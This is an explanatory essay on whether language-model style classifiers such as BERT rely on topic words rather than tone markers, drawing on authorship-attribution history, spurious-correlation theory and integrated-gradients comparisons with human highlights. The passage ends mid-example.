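# Topic words and tone markers: what language models rely on when they classify style

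## Content words, function words and markers of tone

A style classifier is a program that sorts texts by how they are written, not by what they are about. It might label a sentence "polite" or "rude", "positive" or "negative", or name the most likely author of an anonymous essay. Most style classifiers today are neural language models trained on labelled examples. Every example has a subject as well as a style, so the subject can affect how the model classifies the style. *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* (Hayati, Kang and Ungar, 2021) found that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gave the word "baseball" heavy weight when it classified texts as joyful, although human readers did not see the word as a sign of joy.

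Most people would call that a mistake. Explaining what kind of mistake it is requires two ways of dividing up words, which are easy to confuse with each other.

### Two ways to divide a vocabulary

One way to divide words is by grammar, into content words and function words. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, such as "cat", "run" and "lovely". They form an open class, meaning that speakers keep adding to it. Function words are articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, such as "the", "she", "of", "but" and "could". They serve mainly grammatical purposes, and their class is closed. As Kestemont (2014) remarks in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, it is hard to invent a new preposition. Kestemont also cites an estimate that function words make up more than half of the words in everyday speech but less than 0.04% of the vocabulary.

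The other division is between topic words and tone markers. A topic word indicates what a text is about. A tone marker is a word or phrase that itself conveys the style in question, as "lovely", "please" and "could you" do for politeness. Topic words are mostly content words, but content words can also convey style and function words can also indicate the subject, as the examples below show.

| | Tone marker | Signal of topic or genre |
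|---|---|---|
| Content word | "lovely" | "baseball" |
| Function word | "could" in "could you send it?"; "but" in "nice, but slow" | "he", "she" and "they", which are commoner when a writer reports on other people |

Function words can mark a writer's style, but some of them, such as pronouns, also vary with the kind of text. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (Gero, Kedzie and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that rewrites sentences in a different literary style. Its controls include the numbers of conjunctions such as "but", helper verbs such as "could", and third-person pronouns. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of weblogs in which diary entries favoured the first person and entries commenting on outside material favoured the third. A high count of "they" may therefore reflect the writer's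 habits, or just the kind of text, such as commentary on the news.

Context can also change a word's category. "Love" is a tone marker in "I love this camera" and a topic word in the programme of a conference on medieval love poetry.

Deleting a text's content words to remove its topic takes out "baseball", but it also takes out "lovely" and leaves "they". Gero and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart sentences from gothic novels, philosophy books and pulp science fiction, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 86% with only proper nouns hidden, 75% when the researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a grammatical tag, and 80% when they kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Both groups of words therefore identify the genre quite well, but the test does not show how much of the 80% comes from topic words, such as those for spaceships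 and castles, and how much comes from tone, such as a gothic fondness for gloomy adjectives.

### Two meanings of "style"

*Does It Capture STEL?* (Wegmann and Nguyen, 2021) defines style broadly as how someone says something, as opposed to what they say. Researchers use the word for two rather different things within that definition.

Attribute style is a property of a text, such as politeness, formality, emotion or sentiment. A writer can vary it at will, and unrelated writers can share it. Authorial style is the set of choices of form that one writer makes repeatedly across texts. Wang illustrates such choices with close paraphrases, including "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and "We could not find the right care-giver for her". A writer who regularly prefers one kind of phrasing leaves evidence of authorship in the text.

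The literature uses "style" for both formality and an author's characteristic way of writing, so it is easy to apply a result about one to the other. Wang warns against this. A model that can tell formal from informal sentences may not be able to identify authors, and vice versa.

If style is how something is said and content is what is said, sentiment is partly content. A reviewer who changes "lovely" to "dreadful" changes the review's claim as well as its manner. The words that should determine a sentiment label are therefore very often content words, whereas authorship researchers have spent sixty years trying to avoid relying on such words. Researchers still treat sentiment as a kind of style, and much of the best evidence on topic words comes from studies of it.

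### The Federalist Papers and the case for small words

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging the citizens of New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of them, but disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of the essays. The two men wrote in much the same oratorical style, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length was useless for telling them apart.

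Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words and had to decide which ones to rely on. The rate of "war" depends on the subject, so it is high in an essay on the armed forces and low in one on voting. They called such words "contextual" and considered them dangerous. They wanted words whose rate hardly changes with the topic, and the best they found was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

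Few words distinguish Hamilton from Madison that clearly, so the method combines many weak clues. In one of their simplified examples, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model of rare events, four uses have a probability of about 0.0016 if Hamilton wrote the paper and about 0.015 if Madison did. The count therefore multiplies the odds in Madison's favour by roughly ten. Each further word multiplies the odds by its own factor, which is equivalent to adding the factor's logarithm to a running total.

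Mosteller and Wallace began their main study with 165 candidate words and kept 30. The combined odds favoured Madison for all twelve papers. Number 55 was the weakest case, at 80 to 1 after they had lowered the odds to allow for known flaws in their calculation. To their surprise, some very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") contributed more to the odds than "upon" or any of the rarer words that seemed typical of one man.

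A smaller analysis in the same paper is close to the modern problem. The researchers chose and weighted words using half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. They measured the gap between the two authors' average scores in standard deviations. From the first half to the second, the gap for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8, while the gap for ordinary function words fell from 3.5 to 2.5. It fell from 2.7 to 0.9 for a group of more meaningful words, and from 1.3 to 0.3 for words the researchers had marked in advance as possibly highly contextual. Some shrinkage is normal when the most promising words are picked from a large pool, but a group of mostly abstract adverbs and function words, picked in the same way, fell only from 2.5 to 1.9.

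Mosteller and Wallace called two groups of function words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, "dangerously contextual" and advised checking the rest. The bottom row of the table includes a word from each group, "they" and "could".

Before Mosteller and Wallace's study, scholars had usually argued from checklists of striking features, such as an unusual noun. Kestemont explains that these are poor evidence because they are rare, often tied to a topic or genre, and the first thing a forger will copy. Function words are better evidence because every author has to use them, and uses them often enough to count. Writers also seem to have less conscious control over them, although Kestemont notes that the psychological evidence for this comes from readers, not writers. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, credits Mosteller and Wallace with two practices that later researchers kept: looking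 for evidence among frequent words, and combining the evidence from many words that each provide only a little.

Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002, inherits both. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, set out the calculation. Take the *n* most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word *i* and text *D*, find the relative frequency *f*ᵢ(*D*), then express it as a distance from the collection's average μᵢ in units of the standard deviation σᵢ:

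*z*ᵢ(*D*) = (*f*ᵢ(*D*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If "upon" averages 1 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 0.5, a text with 2 per thousand scores +2. The difference between two texts is the sum of the gaps over all the words:

Δ(*D*, *D*′) = Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ(*D*) − *z*ᵢ(*D*′)|

An analyst computes this sum of gaps between the anonymous text and texts by each candidate, then names the candidate with the smallest sum as the author. (Burrows took the mean of the gaps instead, which gives the same ranking.) Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, add the condition that all the documents should belong to one well-defined text type.

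Delta, known as a function-word method, also relies on content words when its word list is long. In the English novels that Evert and colleagues studied, the words ranked 901 to 905 by frequency include "gold", "Robert" and "sky". Words beyond about rank 100 would be too rare to affect the total much without the division by σᵢ, which gives "sky" a weight comparable to that of "the". Burrows wanted to treat all the words as potentially equal markers, but this also lets subject matter influence the result.

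### What a neural classifier does

A Delta profile is a list of numbers that a person can interpret, because each number corresponds to a known word. Neural models also turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It usually has hundreds of values, which are set during training and need not have identifiable meanings individually. Software compares two embeddings much as Delta compares two profiles, by the distance or angle between them. Two texts may be close together because they share a style, a subject, or both.

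A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that has gone through two rounds of training. In the first, a developer trains it on a very large body of general text, where it picks up the regularities of the language. In the second, a researcher gives it a much smaller set of texts *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, such as "polite". The model *f* computes a probability for each label, a loss function ℓ measures how far that output is from the right answer, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers θ to make the total loss small:

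minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The formula contains texts, labels and errors. It has no term for the reason behind a label.

That omission leaves room for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label is supposed to mean. Wegmann and Nguyen give the example of people who speak formally in job interviews and casually in bars. A model could do well on such data by rating all talk of jobs as formal and all talk of drinks as informal, and nobody could tell from its score alone whether it had learned to recognize formality.

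Researchers often use an attribution method to compute word-importance scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a particular output. Hayati and colleagues applied a variant of integrated gradients to BERT. This method starts from a blank input and moves in small steps towards the real one, adding up how strongly the output responds to each part of the text along the way. Each word gets a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the word pushed the output towards the label and negative if it pushed it away. Other methods divide the credit differently and can give different scores for the same sentence.

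### The question

Does a model rely on topic words where tone markers should decide, and would its explanation show it?

A classifier can be said to rely on a topic word if replacing that word sharply changes its prediction even though the tone stays the same. For example, "We had a lovely afternoon at the baseball" is just as joyful with "chess" in place of "baseball". If the classifier's probability for joy drops sharply after the change, it was relying on the topic word. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidences between topic and tone. Authorial style should be classified by a writer's habits rather than by markers of tone, but here too a model may rely on topic, identifying a sportswriter by the subject of sport instead of by those habits.

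A model can pass the half about explanations and fail the other half, or the reverse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the importance scores for the baseball sentence highlight "lovely", which any reader would find convincing. If the swap to "chess" then changes the answer, the explanation was plausible but not faithful. Someone who had checked only the highlighted words would have approved a classifier that relied on the sport.

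## Why training rewards topic vocabulary

During training, a model can lower its loss by using any word that helps predict the labels, whether the word conveys the style or just happens to appear in texts with that label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, observe that the standard tools of statistical learning cannot separate spurious associations from genuine ones. How much a word helps depends on how reliably it predicts the label and how often it occurs, so a common topic word can lower the loss more than a rare tone marker.

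### Two words in a thousand reviews

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 film reviews, half are negative. The topic word "horror" occurs in 100 reviews, 70 of them negative. The tone marker "dreadful" occurs in 10 reviews, 9 of them negative.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a share *p* of a group of reviews is negative, the uncertainty about the label of any one review in the group is

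*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For the whole collection, *p* is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. The uncertainty is 0.881 bits for the 100 reviews that contain "horror" and 0.9986 bits for the other 900, of which 430 are negative. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.881 + 0.9 × 0.9986 ≈ 0.987 bits, so knowing whether a review contains "horror" removes about 0.013 bits. For "dreadful", the uncertainty is 0.469 bits in the 10 reviews that contain it and almost exactly 1 bit in the rest, so knowing whether a review contains it removes about 0.005 bits.

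Statisticians call this saving "mutual information". With the usual logarithmic loss, it is also the most that a classifier given only that word can lower its average loss. "Horror" can therefore lower the loss about two and a half times as much as "dreadful", although "dreadful" is more reliable where it occurs.

| | "horror" | "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain the word | 100 | 10 |
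| Share of those that are negative | 70% | 90% |
| Uncertainty removed in a review that contains it | 0.12 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information about the label, averaged over all reviews | 0.013 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this word | 54.0% | 50.8% |

A real classifier can use both words. One that added up evidence as Mosteller and Wallace did would give "dreadful" more weight, because "dreadful" multiplies the odds of a negative review by nine and "horror" by only 2.3. But "dreadful" doesn't help with the 990 reviews that lack it, and at least 90 of those contain "horror", so the topic word remains nearly as useful after the classifier learns the tone marker. Sometimes the topic word gets the greater weight. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found that a simple film-review classifier gave more weight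 to "seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, than to "failure".

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test that takes both reliability and frequency into account. Let *p* be the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, *p*₀ the share to expect if the word were uninformative, and *n* the number of occurrences:

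*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

For "horror", *z* is 0.2/0.05 = 4.0. For "dreadful", it is 0.4/0.158, or about 2.5. The formula relies on an approximation that holds for large *n*, and "dreadful" occurs only ten times. The exact chance of nine or more negatives in ten is 1.1%, compared with 0.6% under the approximation. Either way, the statistical evidence of a link is stronger for the topic word.

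Other measures rank the words differently. Pointwise mutual information, which many earlier studies used, compares *p* with *p*₀ and ignores frequency. It ranks "dreadful" above "horror", and a word that occurs only once, in a negative review, above both. Local mutual information multiplies by frequency and can rank common words too high. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that the top of the list from this measure was full of very common word pairs, many of which pointed to the label less than half the time. After the frequency was replaced with its logarithm, the top fifteen were all more than 85% reliable.

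Gardner and colleagues also model how such links get into a dataset. Suppose reviews that mention "horror" are equally likely to be positive or negative, but whoever assembles the collection discards a fraction *r* of the positive ones. The negative share among those left is 1/(2 − *r*), so discarding 57% produces the 70% in the example. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not weaken the link. With 2,000 reviews in the same proportions, the share is still 70%, and *z* rises from 4.0 to 5.7. The higher *z* matters because a researcher who tests thousands of words has to set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. The threshold is about 5 for the 28,000 words of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other.

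Gardner and colleagues argue more broadly that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should be informative on its own. They call such a task a competency problem. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its meaning, and so doesn't decide on that word alone. By this standard, "dreadful" is as much an artifact of the data as "horror". They accept that a system built only to sort film reviews gains from using "amazing", but they object to treating its score as proof that it understands how people express sentiment.

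To test whether models learn such links, the researchers gave trained classifiers one word at a time. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly linked to it than for the 50 least linked. The gap was 2 points for a model trained on about a hundredth as much data. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

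Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the argument groups two different things together. In a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

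Eisenstein calls a word informative if its presence changes the odds of a label, and calls the label invariant to a word if changing the word doesn't change the correct label. A word can be informative even though the label is invariant to it, as with "pizza". A word can also be uninformative even though the label depends on it. Suppose that half of positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". Each of these words is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so none is informative, but swapping "delicious" for "disappointing", or "is" for "isn't", reverses the correct label.

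In Eisenstein's toy grammar, every word is uninformative only if that exact balance holds and food and sentiment are also unlinked. Real reviewers write "delicious" far more often than "isn't disappointing", and nobody would call that a bias. Informativeness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a word to be a harmful shortcut, and finding the harmful ones takes knowledge of the task. This view seems a better guide for a style classifier than the standard set by Gardner and colleagues, which would rule out "lovely" as evidence of politeness even though the harmful shortcut is "baseball".

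An experiment on BERT supports treating sentiment words separately. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model rewrite film reviews to remove a word that predicted the label while keeping the sentiment. For all 13 words that occurred often enough to test, the average change in BERT's prediction was below one percentage point and not statistically significant. The words correlated with the label because they expressed it, and BERT did not depend on any one of them. The experiment covered only one training run of one model.

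### The causal definition

Kaushik and colleagues put the distinction in causal terms: an association between a cue and a label is spurious if changing the cue would not change the correct label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on the model. Let *Z* be something that should not matter, such as a film's genre, and *X*(*z*) the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant if

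*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

Replacing "baseball" with "chess" is a check of this kind. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call it an invariance test and pair it with a sensitivity test, in which the researcher makes the smallest change that should reverse the label. Researchers need both because a classifier that labeled everything "negative" would pass the invariance test.

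Veitch and colleagues describe two ways the word "horror" can be correlated with a review's sentiment without causing it. One is a common cause. Fans of romantic comedies, for example, may give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, "horror" will predict praise. The word can therefore predict negative reviews in one dataset and positive reviews in another, even though its meaning is the same in both.

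Some cues are neither clearly genuine nor clearly irrelevant. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort cues by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that label to the one in question. For sentiment, the film title "Titanic" scores zero on both. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since its effect depends on what it negates. Joshi and colleagues still class "not" as spurious because it cannot determine the label alone, but they argue that even an ideal reader must rely on it.

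Many tone markers, like "not", have effects that depend on the words around them. "Could" is polite in "could you send it?" and reproachful in "how could you?", so a politeness classifier should respond to both the word and its surroundings. The classifier should ignore a topic word like "Titanic", but making it ignore "could" would remove part of what it is meant to judge.

### When topic is fair evidence

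A spurious cue may still improve predictions, and Wang and Culotta point out that it often does no harm while its link to the label holds. In the invented example, a classifier that labels every review containing "horror" negative and every other review positive is right 54% of the time, and it will do equally well on new reviews in the same proportions. On a site where only 30 of the 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative, but half of all reviews are still negative, it is right 46% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

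Veitch and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in BERT. They trained it to predict whether readers had found a clothing review helpful, using data in which they had made helpfulness correlate with star rating. Here, sentiment was the irrelevant cue. Accuracy fell steeply as the correlation weakened and then reversed in the test data, ending below chance. Models penalized during training for relying on sentiment lost less accuracy, but they did somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the correlation still held.

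Whether a classifier should use topic depends on the application. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and say that predicting sentiment from genre may be reasonable in some applications. For example, an estimate of how many of a site's reviewers were dissatisfied this month might sensibly include genre, if the site hasn't changed. But a judgment about whether a particular writer was rude should not use the subject of the message, because the label is supposed to describe the writing. A classifier that is accurate on average can also be unfair to particular people. In Wang and Culotta's example, a classifier may label comments toxic because they mention ethnic groups that are often targets of harassment.

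### Simplicity bias

Frequency explains why topic words lower the loss. Neural networks may also rely on them because of simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when more complex ones predict as well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the labels. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. On artificial data, networks relied on a simple cue that could reach 95% accuracy and ignored complex ones that could reach 100%. Shah and colleagues proved the bias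 for small networks on one stylized dataset, measured it on artificial and image data, and conjectured that it holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and proved it for networks with one hidden layer.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem that is closer to the problem of tone. The label depends on two inputs together, neither of which is informative alone, like "isn't" and "delicious" in the balanced reviews. A third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. In this setting, a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It ends up almost always right on examples that fit the shortcut and almost always wrong on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real rule if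 the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to be vanishingly rare. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

Frequency comes back in Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, who analysed linear networks trained on clustered data. They proved that a network learns the cues of large clusters faster and that these cues keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, a cue's final weight is

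*w* = *πm* / (*v* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the training data, *m* the strength of the cue and *v* the average variation within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *v* = 0.1, a cue found in a tenth of the examples gets a weight of 0.5, and one found in a hundredth gets 0.09. Without variation both would get 1. Experiments on image networks showed a similar pattern.

More data can reduce reliance on topic, up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. Each candidate rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits per example to correct its errors. Suppose a topic rule takes 100 bits plus 0.3 per review, and a tone rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per review. The topic rule gives the shorter description for up to 4,500 reviews, and the tone rule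 does after that. With far more data, a still more complex rule may give the shortest description, such as one that identifies the site a review came from and applies that site's link between genre and sentiment. Reliance on topic could then return. Marty and colleagues confirmed the predicted switches between rules on coloured and watermarked digits, not on text.

Applying these results to style classifiers is therefore still a conjecture, but work on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and its successors, gives it some support. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites findings that transformers favour simple functions more than an older type of language network does, and have trouble learning functions whose output depends on small changes to the input. A preference for simple functions doesn't by itself favour "horror" over "dreadful", since each is a single word. It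 should matter most where tone depends on a combination of words, as in irony, negation or an indirect request, and a topic word is a simpler way to predict the same label.

### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model starts with a great deal of information about content. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, to tell English Bible translations apart. During training, they tested how easily a simple probe could match the same passage across translations using the model's internal numbers. This was easy at the start and stayed easy when the passage gave away the translation (a content overlap, α, of 0). The more passages the translations shared, the faster and further the probe's success fell, and it was lowest when all of them covered the same passages (α of 1). Fine-tuning therefore removed more of the content information when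 content was less useful for predicting the label.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a reason to expect trouble from such a starting point. It distinguishes how well a cue predicts from how easily a network can extract it, and reports that networks can favor an easily extracted cue over a more predictive one. Its experiments on realistic data used image networks, so applying this finding to pretrained text models is also an inference.

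Pretraining also helps a model learn from exceptions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that models such as BERT resist shortcuts better than models trained from scratch because they generalize from a few counterexamples. The advantage disappeared when counterexamples were very scarce. Their tasks involved comparing two sentences, but the finding implies that adding a handful of glowing horror reviews to a style dataset may help more than adding many reviews of the usual kind.

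Stronger pretraining does not weaken every shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues that predicted labels in a sentence-pair dataset by editing each one out while preserving the correct answer. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither model relied on it, so a strong link in the data does not prove that a model uses the cue. On online comments, RoBERTa did worse than BERT. For the combination of identity group and label with the lowest accuracy, RoBERTa was right 56% of the time and BERT 59%, because better pretraining had not separated mentions of identity from toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava's editing method works only for cues that a programmer can write as a yes-or-no rule, such as the presence of "never". Topic as a whole cannot be written that way, and they list topic and style shortcuts among those the method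 cannot detect.

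## Comparing the model's important words with the words people highlight

Topic words can lower a classifier's training loss, but a particular classifier may not rely on them. One way to look for such reliance is to compare the words people say convey a text's style with the words that mattered most to the model. Hayati and colleagues did this for BERT with a dataset they named Hummingbird.

### The Hummingbird dataset

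The researchers trained BERT to detect eight styles: politeness, sentiment, offensiveness, anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness. They used requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for politeness, film reviews for sentiment, and tweets for the other six styles. They then ran the classifiers on texts held back from training and used the scores to choose 500 of those texts: 50 polite, 50 impolite, 50 positive, 50 negative, 100 offensive, and 40 for each of the five emotions.

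In late 2020 they hired 622 people in the United States through the website Prolific. Three workers judged each pair of a text and a style, which made 4,000 pairs. Each worker decided whether the text had the style and, if so, highlighted the words that gave that impression. A word's human score is the average of the workers' marks:

*H*(*w*) = (*h*₁(*w*) + *h*₂(*w*) + … + *h*ₖ(*w*)) / *k*

Here *k* is the number of workers, and *h* is 1 for a word marked as a sign of the style, −1 for a sign of its opposite, and 0 for an unmarked word. If two of three workers highlight "lovely" as polite, it scores 0.67. If one worker marks a word as polite, another marks it as impolite and the third leaves it unmarked, it scores 0, the same as a word that nobody marked.

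### How integrated gradients scores a word

The scores for BERT came from a variant of integrated gradients, a method that three Google researchers introduced in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The blank input from which it starts, called the baseline *x*′, is usually a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding. At each point on the straight line from there to the real input *x*, the method measures the gradient, which is how fast the model's output *F* would change if one input number changed slightly. The score for input number *i* is

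IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

where *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

Suppose a toy classifier for joy reads only two words, "lovely" and "baseball", and represents each by a single number, 0 if absent and 1 if present. Its output is

*F* = 0.1 + 0.5 × lovely + 0.3 × lovely × baseball

The probability of joy is 0.1 with neither word, 0.1 with "baseball" alone, 0.6 with "lovely" alone and 0.9 with both. Along the straight line, both inputs equal *t*, so the gradient is 0.5 + 0.3*t* for "lovely" and 0.3*t* for "baseball".

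| Point on the line (*t*) | Output | Gradient for "lovely" | Gradient for "baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.650 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0.644 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Average of the four steps | | 0.688 | 0.188 |
| Exact integral | | 0.650 | 0.150 |

The exact scores are 0.65 and 0.15. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the real input (0.9) and the baseline (0.1). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it makes it possible to check the calculation. The four-step scores add up to 0.875, so four steps are too few. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference in outputs.

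A real model represents each word with hundreds of numbers, and software adds up the scores of those numbers. BERT also splits some words into pieces, so Hayati and colleagues averaged the scores of the pieces.

The score of 0.15 for "baseball" is hard to interpret. Deleting the word from the full text would lower the output by 0.3, while adding it to a blank text would do nothing. The method splits the joint effect of the two words equally between them, so readers can't tell from the scores that the effect was joint. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't describe interactions between inputs.

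Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at 0, and one rises to 1 while the other rises to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, because it alone limited the output. Another method, based on Shapley values, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

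They also used integrated gradients to find an unwanted cue in a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they required. The model had treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Hayati and colleagues later found something similar in BERT.

### Where BERT and the readers differed

Hayati and colleagues computed the correlation between the human scores and BERT's scores across the whole vocabulary. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. The highest values were 0.288 for joy and 0.273 for sentiment. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is only about 8% even for joy.

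As a comparison, the researchers scored each word by how its frequency correlated with the style label. These scores matched the human scores less closely than BERT's did, so BERT's important words were not just the words that occurred most often with each label.

To see which words caused the disagreement, the researchers ranked words by both scores and listed those with the largest differences in rank. They included only words with scores above 0.3.

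| Style | High for people and BERT | High for people only | High for BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | lovely, delightful, loving, smart, trouble | hilarious, thank, moved, good, clear | disappointed, scenes, suffers, hi, optimism |
| Positive sentiment | delightful, lovely, smart, solid, excited | deep, thanks, fun, deftly, best | shocking, scare, move, absolutely, wow |
| Joy | excited, love, entertaining, great, perfect | moved, share, performances, congrats, smile | movies, managing, referring, documentary, baseball |

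The words that were important for both people and BERT are mostly tone markers. Words that scored highly only for BERT include "scenes" for politeness and "movies" and "baseball" for joy. Hayati and colleagues conclude that BERT gives "content words" more weight than people do, and they attribute this to biased training data. Their claim is about topic words specifically, since "lovely" and "delightful" are content words too.

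BERT also missed or misread some tone markers. "Thank" is missing from its top words for politeness. In one polite sentence, readers highlighted "understand", "like" and "accept". BERT also scored "accept" as polite, but it scored "understand" and "like" as rude. Readers saw "charming" as offensive but BERT did not, perhaps because the readers recognized sarcasm.

The researchers then tested the human list and BERT's list separately, labelling a text as having a style if it contained at least one of the list's top words. The human list worked better for most styles, although it came from 500 texts and BERT had trained on thousands. BERT's list did better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear.

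Hayati and colleagues explain each of these exceptions differently. Human readers had marked many swear words as impolite and negative, but few swear words occur in the politeness and sentiment test sets, so those entries in the human list were of little use. For fear, BERT's list included "facebook" and "theatre", which happened to occur in the test tweets. A list with such words can do well on tweets from the same collection and fail on others. The experiment tests the lists and not BERT itself, which never labels a text by looking for a single word. It does show that topic words can help identify fear within one dataset, as expected from how models are trained.

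### What a low correlation can show

The human scores are unreliable. Workers agreed on a text's style 73.2% of the time but on the individual words only 27.7% of the time. Word-level agreement ranged from 20.0% for fear to 33.5% for sentiment. If readers disagree about which words express fear, no model can agree closely with all of them.

Unreliable measurements pull a correlation towards zero. A standard formula in statistics describes by how much:

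observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If the human scores and BERT's scores each had a hypothetical reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.58 would appear as 0.29. Percentage agreement does not convert directly into reliability, but the true correlations are probably higher than the published ones.

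BERT's scores are also noisy, especially for rare words. For offensiveness, the correlation rose from 0.088 to 0.224 when the researchers considered only more frequent words. The longer word lists in their appendix include words that occurred only twice.

*StyLEx* (Hayati, Park and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used the same human scores and attribution method but computed the correlation on a held-out fifth of the texts. Joy, which had the highest correlation in the first study, now had a slightly negative one, −0.03, and the average over all eight styles was 0.04. Only 19 of the 100 held-out texts were joyful, so a few words could have changed the result. The correlation varies too much with the choice of texts to support fine comparisons between styles.

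Even a precise correlation would not measure reliance on topic. Take the sentence "Thanks so much for the lovely baseball cards", in which readers highlight "thanks" and "lovely", and two imaginary politeness classifiers:

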